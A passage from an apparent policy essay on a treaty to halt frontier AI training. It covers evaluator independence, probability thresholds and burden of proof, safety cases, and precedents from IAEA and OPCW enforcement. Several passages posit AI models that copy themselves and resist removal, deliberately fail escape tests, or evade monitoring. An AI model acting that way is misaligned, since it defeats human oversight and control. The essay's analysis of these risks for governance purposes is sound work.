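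A rule that directors can be removed only for cause sounds stronger than a fixed term, but it would probably be unconstitutional in the United States. Under such a rule, a government would have to prove misconduct or incapacity, so it could not dismiss a director for having once worked for Anthropic. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), however, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single head of an agency with significant executive power from dismissal by the president. A director who can shut down an industry's training runs would probably have such power, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

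Courts also work slowly. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. Eight of them sued. That September a judge found that Trump had broken the law, but did not give them their jobs back. If a government fired an official who was about to warn of loss of control, a ruling eight months later would come much too late.

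A treaty would also need a rule for vacancies, because no rule about dismissal would have prevented Fall's resignation. The institute had no permanent head for the almost 16 weeks between Fall's resignation and the Associated Press report. A career deputy could take over automatically, with full power to sign findings. That would be better than handing the job to the head of the parent agency, who has other work and is a political appointee.

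Protected funding would help against a threat like the planned layoffs of February 2025, but it would have done little in 2026, when the White House changed the institute's leadership and stopped its reports without cutting its budget. Congress can also cut protected funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of yearly votes in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. A year later, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. A common fund paid for by all the treaty's parties would be harder for one legislature to cut, though American officials might need permission to accept foreign money.

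A right to publish would have been the most useful safeguard in 2026, because it would have applied directly to the June order. It would need an exception for details that could help attackers, and a government could stretch that exception to cover almost anything. A treaty could limit this by requiring the institute to publish a short statement for each model it tested, saying whether the trigger had been met, and to send the evidence in confidence to the institutes of other parties. The government could redact technical details but not the result. The same rule would have to apply to American and Chinese models, so that neither government could publish only the other's failures.

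A president could still ignore all of this, as the dismissal of the inspectors general shows. The other parties could discourage this by accepting an institute's safety clearances only while it has a properly appointed head, reports on schedule and can publish its results. If a government broke one of these conditions, the other parties would stop accepting its institute's clearances, and companies in that country would need another institute to examine their models before training could continue.

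Under that rule, American clearances would have lapsed in June 2026, when officials ordered the pause, giving the companies a commercial reason to defend the institute's independence. OpenAI, at least, might have needed little persuading, since it had called for a stronger institute the week before the order became public. An alarm from an institute that had lost its standing would remain valid, because a government that wants its companies to keep training has little reason to fake one. Other institutes could repeat the tests in case the government had aimed the alarm at a company it disliked.

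## How certain the finding must be

Even honest testers with full access to a model would rarely be sure that loss of control was near. They would have some alarming results and some reassuring ones, and they would disagree about what the results meant. A halt treaty therefore needs a standard of proof, which sets how probable the danger must be before the deciding authority may act on it. The same test result can justify a halt under one standard and more training under another. The treaty also needs a burden of proof, which settles which side loses when the evidence is too weak to decide.

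### The standards courts use

The lowest relevant legal standard is "reasonable grounds to believe". Canada uses it to decide whether to bar a foreigner as a security risk, and the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Weighing Evidence* explains that it requires more than mere suspicion. The OPCW uses similar words in its findings on chemical attacks. Most civil lawsuits require the claimant's version to be more likely than not, a probability above 50%. American courts ask for "clear and convincing evidence" in weightier civil cases, such as committing someone to hospital against their will, and for proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" before a criminal conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* puts these two standards at roughly 75–80% and 95%, although some judges refuse to define reasonable doubt. Different standards can lead to different outcomes, as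 when a criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995 but the victims' families later won a civil case against him over the same killings.

A standard stated only in words leaves a lot of room for disagreement. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) cites a study in which instructions such as "very likely" and "extremely likely" led to essentially the same verdicts. In another, researchers asked judges how probable violence had to be before they would briefly commit someone to hospital, and the answers ranged from 1% to 56%. Two governments that both promised to stop when AI came "too close" to loss of control could easily disagree as widely about what probability that meant.

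The high criminal standard exists to protect people from punishment for things they did not do. A halt punishes nobody and concerns something that has not happened yet, so it is closer to preventive measures such as hospital commitment. For those, the usual approach is to ask how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Balancing the two mistakes

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed alarm, and *p* the probability that loss of control is near. If the authority orders a halt, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that the halt was unnecessary, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it lets training continue, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. A halt is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as:

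*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed alarm and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in a civil lawsuit. If a missed alarm is 9 times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. Legal scholars have used this reasoning since the 1960s to explain why criminal courts demand so much certainty. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 91%. Reversing the ratio gives 9%, and Jellema quotes a similar suggestion that it might be better for ten harmless people to spend three days in hospital than for one killer to go free.

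Critics object that the formula counts only mistakes and ignores the value of correct decisions. In criminal law, different assumptions about the value of correct verdicts can move the threshold anywhere from 55% to 95%, even if everyone accepts the ten-to-one ratio. The objection matters less for a halt. If a justified halt costs as much as a needless one, a threshold of 10% rises only to about 11%. A bigger problem is that a halt may not work. If it would prevent only half the harm, because secret projects continue, the 10% threshold becomes 18%.

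### A worked case

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real models. Suppose 5% of frontier models are close to escaping control. A test catches 80% of these models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models. That makes 135 positive results, of which 40 are correct, so a model that tests positive has about a 30% chance of being dangerous. The other 865 models test negative, and 10 of them (about 1.2%) are dangerous.

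An authority that had to find the danger more likely than not would never order a halt based on this test. One with a 10% threshold would order a halt after a positive result but not after a negative one. One with a 1% threshold would order a halt even after a negative result, because the probability of danger would still be 1.2%. A second negative result would lower that to about 0.3%, but only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons.

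The 10% threshold is the only one of the three under which this test changes anything, but 95 of the 135 positive results, or 70%, would be false alarms. If institutes tested 20 frontier models a year, they would raise about two false alarms and somewhat less than one correct one. Governments might tolerate that if each alarm paused a single model, but hardly if each one stopped the whole industry.

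### What each mistake would cost

The most obvious harm from a false alarm is that new medicines and other benefits of better models would arrive later, though people could keep using existing models. This harm is fairly modest for a short halt and grows with every month the halt continues.

A false alarm could also help countries outside the treaty. If the leading companies are six months ahead of a rival that never joined, a needless six-month halt would erase that lead. If that rival is also careless about safety, the false alarm makes loss of control more likely. This harm depends heavily on who has signed, so the same evidence could justify a halt under a treaty that includes China and the United States but not under one that leaves out either country.

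The loss of trust from a false alarm is harder to measure. In 2009 the WHO declared swine flu a pandemic. When the disease turned out milder than many had feared, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. An AI authority that had raised two false alarms would find it much harder to get a third warning taken seriously, even if it was correct.

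A missed alarm could be far worse than a false one because people may be unable to undo it. After a false alarm, they can restart a training run within days, but they cannot easily recall a model that has copied itself across the internet and is resisting removal. Not every missed alarm would end this way, since the authority might catch the danger at the next test, or people might stop the model after it had done limited damage. The chance to test again helps a lot when progress is slow, but much less when AI speeds up its own development, because the harm may come before the next test.

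A missed alarm looks many times worse than a false one, which is a reason to set the threshold well below 50%. How far below depends on how each government weighs growth, security and the risk of catastrophe. Jellema warns that experts can hide such judgements in labels like "high risk", which courts usually follow without asking about the trade-off behind them. Testers should report a probability, and whoever has the authority to set the limit should decide whether the risk is unacceptable.

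### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

The formula requires a probability, and estimating one for loss of control is very difficult. Engineers can work out how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail because they have observed thousands of them, but there is no comparable record of AI systems coming close to escaping. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that existing tests mostly measure isolated problems, and that it is unclear how to combine them into an overall risk. It proposes 13 measurable aspects, grouped under misaligned motives, the ability to do harm, and evasion of monitoring. This is a reasonable way to organise the evidence, and it makes sense to worry most about a model that scores badly on all three. But turning those scores into a reliable probability would require comparing them with real cases of lost control,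 which everyone hopes to avoid.

The hardest number to agree on is the initial estimate of how many models are dangerous. In the worked case, someone who started at 1% would put the risk after a positive test at about 7.5%, while someone who started at 20% would put it at 67%. Under a 10% threshold, the first would let training continue and the second would halt it, although both had read the same result and calculated correctly.

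They could at least agree on the strength of the test. A dangerous model is eight times as likely as a safe one to test positive (80% against 10%), and this likelihood ratio doesn't depend on what anyone believed beforehand. Institutes could estimate it by running the test on models in which another team had planted dangerous tendencies. A standing panel could set the starting probability that a model is dangerous at regular intervals, before anyone knew whose model would be tested next. The panel's figure would still be partly a guess, but negotiators would not be arguing about it with a particular company's future at stake.

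Some American laws add a second standard, for how sure the court must be of the probability itself. A court may have to find "beyond a reasonable doubt" that someone is "likely" to cause serious harm. Jellema describes one tool for predicting reoffending that had to predict a risk of 65% before a court could be 90% confident that the true risk was above 50%. A standard like this would work badly for a halt. If plausible estimates of the danger ran from 0.1% to 40%, nobody could be 90% confident that it exceeded 10%, so the experts' uncertainty would allow training to continue.

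A second standard makes more sense for facts about the past. Testers should be very sure, for example, that a model really copied itself, rather than appearing to because of a setup error. The treaty should not require the same certainty about what the model will do next month, because testers cannot have it.

### When the stakes swamp the formula

The formula sets a very low threshold when the danger is extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each, roughly the value American regulators place on preventing a death, come to $80 quadrillion. If a needless halt costs $1 trillion, a missed alarm is 80,000 times worse and the threshold is about one in 80,000. In the worked case, a model would need six independent clean tests in a row to get below it. Counting the lives of future generations would lower the threshold further, until almost any suspicion justified a halt and the conditional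 treaty became an immediate ban.

Some supporters of a ban would accept this conclusion. But people are bad at judging very small probabilities, and no test available today could distinguish a risk of one in 80,000 from one in 8 million. A needless halt could also lead to the same catastrophe by letting a reckless outsider cause it. If the chance of that were one in 1,000, the threshold would be about 0.1%, however many lives were at stake, because the lives appear on both sides of the calculation and cancel out. A single assumption that nobody can check would therefore make the threshold 80 times higher.

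The formula is therefore more useful for ordinary comparisons than for extreme ones. It gives a good reason to reject "more likely than not" as the standard for a halt, but it doesn't show whether the right threshold is 1% or 0.001%. Governments would have to negotiate that figure, as they do other limits on public risk.

### Who has to prove what

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) assumes that someone will have to prove a model dangerous before governments or companies do anything costly. Most current tests are poor at this. If a model fails a biology test, it probably cannot help a terrorist make a virus, but if it passes, sceptics can reply that answering questions is much easier than laboratory work. Companies then write a harder test, and the same dispute begins again.

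Righetti would work backwards from a test so realistic that passing it would be conclusive. In one hypothetical version, people with no expertise try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each gets $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months, and half also get an AI mentor. If the AI group did much better, few officials could dismiss the result. They would still need to agree beforehand on what counts as a pass, and Righetti asks whether 5% of participants would have to succeed, or 50%.

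Agreeing on the test in advance is good advice for a halt treaty, but it suits biological weapons better than loss of control. The equivalent test for loss of control would give a model a real chance to escape from a realistic network, which could cause the accident the testers want to prevent. If the model doesn't escape, that is also less reassuring, because it may have failed on purpose. And three months is a long time to wait when the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every three or four months.

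*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) argues that the developer should bear the burden of proof. It criticises companies' own safety policies for treating a model as safe until auditors show that it already has dangerous abilities, by which time it may be too late to act. Under its proposal, a company would have to give regulators "affirmative evidence" of safety before a risky training run, such as a convincing case that the model could not deceive people on its own initiative. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is normal in high-risk industries with mature rules. A drug company, for example, must show that its product is safe before selling it.

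Nobody knows how to provide evidence that advanced AI is safe, as Miotti and Wasil admit. A treaty that requires developers to prove safety would therefore stop all training above the chosen size on its first day. That may be the right policy, but it is a ban, and governments willing to sign only a conditional treaty would probably recognize it as one.

Negotiators who settle either the threshold or the burden of proof may unknowingly settle the other. Suppose again that 5% of untested models are dangerous. With a 1% threshold, training cannot start until someone produces reassuring evidence, so the burden is effectively on the developer. With a 10% threshold, training can continue until someone produces alarming evidence, so the burden is on the authority.

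The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues puts the burden of proof on the developer in one provision and on the institutes in another. Under the first, the institutes must "be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk. Under the second, states must pause development only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable. In the worked case, a cautious institute might not be convinced that a model with one clean test and a remaining risk of 1.2% was safe, yet would have no basis for finding that it was dangerous. The developer would presumably carry on, because only the second provision leads to a pause.

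A treaty could resolve this by shifting the burden of proof once the trigger is met. The authority would have to show that the probability of loss of control had passed an agreed level before a halt could begin. After that, any developer that wanted to resume would have to show that its own model was safe. Barten's article in TIME proposes a similar rule, exempting developers who can show a risk below 0.002% per year. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty also requires safety to be shown before the ban ends, since the ban may be lifted only on "compelling evidence". Under this arrangement, a halt would still need a finding of danger to begin, but companies could not restart merely because that finding was old.

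### Safety cases and numerical limits

Developers in other industries usually meet such a burden with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to British nuclear regulation in 1965. The method has since spread to cars, healthcare and tall buildings. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this model will not escape our control during training", and splits it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Reviewers then look for gaps in the argument. The case covers one use in one setting, and the developer must update it when either changes.

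For today's weaker models, the simplest safety argument is that they lack the abilities needed to escape, which tests can partly support. This argument stops working as models approach the level of danger a halt treaty is meant to address. The developer then has to argue that the model would not try to escape, or that safeguards would stop it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it would try, a 10% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt, and a 10% chance that the escaped copy would survive. If these chances are independent, the overall risk is 0.1%. But a model that would try to escape may also be good at avoiding monitors. If monitoring would miss half of its attempts, the risk rises to 0.5%. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time on whether the safeguards could all fail together.

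A safety case also needs a limit to be measured against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives examples from other industries. The chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly avoid such numbers and instead set limits on what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance and noted that the developer had no criteria for accepting risks from misaligned AI.

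Many companies also judge a model by its "marginal risk", meaning how much danger it adds compared with some baseline. This could defeat a halt treaty, because if the baseline is a rival's model that is already nearly out of control, each company can truthfully report that its own model adds very little danger, and no company stops.

The American goal for nuclear core damage, one in 10,000 per year, is not a requirement. Proposals for AI often cite it, and Scholefield and colleagues use it as an example of the limits that other industries require developers to meet. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commissioners left a core-damage figure out of their 1986 policy and adopted two health objectives, under which a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying from accidents or cancer. In 1990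 they accepted the one in 10,000 figure as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging their regulations, but said that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

The Americans use the number to check whether their rules are strict enough, and then license each plant under the rules. Negotiators of a halt treaty could similarly agree on a tolerable risk and use it to choose concrete limits, such as how often a model may succeed at copying itself in a test. The deciding authority would then apply those limits without calculating the chance of catastrophe each time.

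The nuclear numbers are harder to apply to AI. Barten's 0.002% a year is five times stricter than the core-damage goal, but twenty times looser than the 1986 policy's proposed guideline of one in a million per year for large releases of radiation. Even a large release harms only one region. If loss of control killed everyone, a yearly risk of 0.002% would mean an average of 160,000 deaths a year, which no nuclear regulator would accept.

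### Stopping by degrees

If the authority can only halt or carry on, it has to use one threshold for everything. Milder responses do less harm when they turn out to be unnecessary, so the authority can begin them at lower probabilities. A similar principle in preventive justice, which Jellema takes from the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin, is that a government should not lock someone up if a less intrusive measure would reduce the risk enough.

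The table uses an illustrative scale on which a missed alarm counts as a loss of 1,000. A response is justified only if its benefits outweigh the extra loss it causes compared with the response above it.

| Response | Cost if unnecessary | Share of the harm it prevents | Worth using above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections | 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Thirty-day pause | 10 | 50% | 3% |
| Full halt | 100 | 90% | 18% |

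Without the milder options, a full halt would be worthwhile above a 10% risk. With them, the threshold rises to 18%, because a pause already prevents half the harm at a tenth of the cost. In the worked case, the untested model has a 5% risk, so training would pause while testers examined it. A positive result would raise the estimated risk to 30% and lead to a full halt. A clean result would lower it to 1.2%, and training could resume under closer inspection.

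Miotti's draft also works in steps, but sorts models by computing power. Developers are free to continue below 10²¹ FLOP, must show that they follow safeguards between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, and must stop above 10²⁴. A computing threshold is much easier to verify than a probability, but it treats a well-controlled model the same as a badly behaved one of the same size.

The main danger of a graded response is that governments would stop at the milder steps. A minister who dreads ordering a full halt can always ask for another month of inspections. More steps also mean more thresholds to dispute, and a fast-moving danger may cause harm before officials reach a full halt. The treaty could reduce these problems by letting the authority go straight to a full halt, and by keeping a temporary pause in force until the authority has published its finding.

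## What happened when the IAEA and the OPCW found states in breach

Governments may reject a finding they dislike even if it meets the standard of proof they agreed to. The best evidence of how they do this comes from the IAEA and the OPCW, whose inspectors have accused several governments of breaking the rules on nuclear and chemical weapons. Robinson and Üzümcü are optimistic about governing AI, and Üzümcü has experience with such disputes. He headed the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, while Syria and Russia were disputing its findings.

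### Who investigates and who decides

At both the IAEA and the OPCW, technical staff gather the evidence and member governments decide how to respond. Countries without nuclear weapons sign "safeguards agreements" with the IAEA that require them to declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to a Board of Governors made up of 35 member governments. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board decides whether a country is in "non-compliance". If it is, the Board calls on the country to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off technical help and recommend that the General Conference, which includes all the agency's members, suspend the country's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. But only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country,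 and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

The IAEA's Statute does not define non-compliance. Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, complains in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the term's meaning was still in dispute more than 35 years after the agency adopted its model agreement. He asks why the Board never reported South Korea and Egypt to the Security Council after their undeclared nuclear work came to light in 2004 and 2005. The quantities were small and both governments cooperated, which is a fair reason for leniency. But both are also American partners, and a government that the Board does report can ask why it was treated more harshly.

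The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, investigate suspected breaches. An Executive Council of 41 governments and a yearly Conference of all members make the decisions. The Conference can suspend a member's rights and refer serious cases to the United Nations. Since 2018 the secretariat has had an Investigation and Identification Team, which names those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria but cannot punish them.

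### North Korea in 1993

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had done so several times and might therefore have more plutonium than it admitted. Inspectors asked to see two sites where they suspected it stored nuclear waste. North Korea refused and accused the agency of serving the United States, which had supplied satellite photographs. On 12 March 1993 it gave three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

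The Board set a deadline of 31 March for access and found North Korea in non-compliance the next day, by 28 votes to 2 with four abstentions. China and Libya voted against, The Independent reported at the time. The Board also declared that the agency could not verify that North Korea had kept all its nuclear material out of weapons, according to the Director General's briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993), and did not need to show that North Korea had built a bomb.

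In May the Security Council asked North Korea to comply but did not mention sanctions, which China opposed. North Korea replied that it would treat any sanctions as "a declaration of war", The Independent reported. It suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before the withdrawal was to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The arrangement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

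IAEA inspectors had good grounds for their suspicions about North Korea in 1993, and the agency's Board found the country in breach within a day of its deadline. But the freeze on North Korea's nuclear programme came from talks with the United States, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions on the programme only after North Korea tested a bomb, 13 years after the Board's finding.

### Iran from 2003 to 2006

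The Board moved much more slowly against Iran. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material, how it was processed, and where. This was enough for a finding of non-compliance, but the Board did not make one because Iran had agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment, which can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

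Iran resumed part of this work in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela against and Russia and China among the 12 abstentions. The resolution, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005), relies on the breaches described in the November 2003 report, so the governments had waited almost two years to act on evidence they already had. They also postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) replied that the split vote showed the lack of an international consensus and pressure from "certain powers with excessive ambitions".

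In January 2006 Iran removed IAEA seals from nuclear equipment. On 4 February the Board voted by 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that Russia and China had agreed to support reporting Iran in a compromise on 30 January. Iran retaliated by ending the wider inspections it had been allowing voluntarily.

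No member vetoed action, and the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in July and imposed sanctions in December, just over three years after the inspectors' report. Further sanctions followed until 2010 and helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited its stock of enriched uranium and gave inspectors much better access. This is probably the best result of either organisation's findings, and it depended on the support of Russia and China.

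### Iran since June 2025

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually expanded its enrichment and cut back the inspectors' access. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025); two members did not vote. The resolution (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025) concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several places, most of it left over from a secret programme that ended in the early 2000s. As in 2005, the Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

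Iran announced the same day that it would build another enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Israel had prepared the attack well before the vote, so the finding probably did not cause it. But the timing made it easy for Iran to portray the agency as an accomplice of its enemies, and Iran then suspended cooperation with it.

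That September, Iran and the agency agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Two months later, the Board passed a resolution urging Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and Iran formally cancelled the agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the referral needed a resolution separate from the finding. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) expected little to come of it because Russia and China could veto any response.

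Security Council members were already divided over older sanctions on Iran. The 2015 nuclear deal had let a participant bring back earlier UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure to bring the sanctions back in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A year later, they vetoed an American proposal to renew the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it and two abstained, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). Russia argued that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue when the resolution behind the deal expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

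When the Council met on 27 October 2026 to discuss the Board's report, Russia said the meeting itself was illegal, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack.

The inspectors therefore know much less than they did before the finding. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that since June 2025 inspectors have been unable to verify 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, so by November the inspectors had missed about 17. They were also due to visit a newly disclosed enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and they still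 do not know exactly where it is. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that their only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

### Syria and the OPCW

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under a deal between the United States and Russia, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction, but reports of chemical attacks continued. The OPCW's fact-finding mission could establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons. In 2015 the Security Council unanimously set up a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify who had used them. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks.

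In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. On 24 October, two days before the investigators were due to report on it, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. They blamed the Syrian government in their report. Russia objected that they had not visited the town and had relied on samples other people had collected. In November it vetoed two more attempts to renew the mandate, and the investigation closed.

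Other governments then moved the work to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify attackers, and the secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do this. The team needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone carried out an attack, a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court's. In April 2020 it concluded by that standard that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine.

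The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons concerned, but it did not. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW. No member had received this penalty before. It came four years after the attacks and deprived Syria of one vote among 193. No court could have convicted a pilot on the team's evidence alone, but the team's lower standard of proof was suitable for a penalty this mild. A halt would impose far greater losses on its members, and a government facing one would probably challenge a low standard much more forcefully than Syria did.

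### Iraq in 2003

Governments went to war in Iraq despite the inspectors' evidence. The Security Council had sent inspectors back in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger, part of the case against Iraq, were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, was less definite. He said Iraq had left important questions open but was cooperating more, and he wanted some months to finish the work.

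The United States and Britain trusted their own intelligence and invaded Iraq on 20 March. American-led search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The inspectors had been right about the nuclear programme. But they could not prove that nothing remained hidden, and the two governments did not think Iraq deserved the benefit of the doubt.

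Iraq shows that governments may act on their own suspicions even after inspectors have found little to support them. Negotiators of an AI treaty tend to worry more about governments that ignore a warning. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the agency would recommend strikes on AI hardware in some cases, but a country with good intelligence services might strike without waiting for a recommendation.

Inspectors have also missed real dangers. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site without discovering the secret weapons programme partly based there. The agency had concentrated on material that Iraq declared. After the war exposed this failure, the agency's members agreed on wider inspection rights, which many countries have accepted.

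### How governments rejected the findings

**Attacks on the method.** Russia complained that investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun to collect their own samples. This was partly reasonable, since investigators prefer to do so, but the town was in rebel-held territory and the visit would have been dangerous. Two former OPCW inspectors disputed how the organisation had handled its investigation of a 2018 chlorine attack in Douma. Russia and Syria used leaked documents from the dispute to discredit the investigation, but the OPCW's Director-General rejected the inspectors' criticisms and stood by the investigation's conclusions. A deciding authority for AI will have dissenters too, and would do better to publish their arguments alongside its finding than to have them leaked.

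AI evidence would be easier to check than evidence of a chemical attack in that a second institute can rerun a test on an exact copy of the model. Disputes over what the result meant would be harder to settle. Chemists agree on how to identify sarin, but AI researchers do not agree on how often a model must misbehave in a simulation before it is close to escaping control.

**Claims of bias.** In September 2026 Iran's ambassador to the UN in Vienna called the Board's resolution a "political tool" that had damaged confidence in the agency's independence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Another Iranian official complained that the countries that had bombed the sites were now using the disruption as a pretext. The charge of bias has some force, because the United States helped propose the resolution while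 at war with Iran. But it is a poor answer to the original finding, which concerned uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain for years before the bombing. Governments can often make such a charge sound plausible by criticising the countries that voted and ignoring the evidence.

**Withdrawing access.** Iran reduced inspections after the vote of February 2006, suspended cooperation after the bombing in June 2025 and cancelled an agreement on inspections after the vote that November. The inspectors lost information just when they most needed it. Iran also has good reason to worry about secrecy, as any country under attack does, because inspectors' notes could be used to choose targets. The Associated Press reports that Iran wrote to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. AI examiners would collect information equally useful to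 an attacker, such as where a country keeps its chips and how it protects its best model.

Outsiders may also try to steal such information. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. A body that held test results for the most advanced American and Chinese models would be a more attractive target.

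**Vetoes and legal objections.** A government with a powerful ally may not need to answer the evidence. Russia ended the joint investigation in Syria with a veto. In 2026 Russia and China combined a veto with the claim that the Security Council no longer had grounds to discuss Iran's nuclear programme. Arms Control Today reports that the two countries and Iran also jointly condemned the IAEA Board's decision to report Iran, saying it "lacks a legal basis". Such legal arguments are useful to governments because they can go on for years without anyone looking at the inspection reports.

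### What the findings achieved

Findings of breach worked best when the government wanted to cooperate. A new Romanian government revealed its predecessor's secret plutonium work in 1992, and Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003. The IAEA Board found breaches in both cases and reported them to the Security Council for information only. Syria's new authorities also cooperated after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, letting OPCW inspectors visit suspected sites that Assad's government had never declared. The inspectors had a good idea of what to ask about because they had already spent years investigating.

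When a hostile government was found in breach, the finding mostly gave other countries a shared basis for action. Governments that disagreed about Iran in 2006 could refer to the same inspection reports, which made it easier to agree on sanctions. Because the OPCW reported who bombed Ltamenah in Syria, countries have not had to start from rival intelligence claims. These benefits took a long time to appear.

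| Case | Main report by investigators | Decision by member governments | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Early 1993 | April 1993 | UN sanctions, October 2006 |
| Iran | November 2003 | September 2005 | UN sanctions, December 2006 |
| Syria | April 2020, on attacks in March 2017 | July 2020 | Loss of OPCW voting rights, April 2021 |
| Iran | May 2025 | June 2025 | None for this finding by early December 2026 |

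The table leaves out the sanctions of September 2025, since those punished breaches of the 2015 deal.

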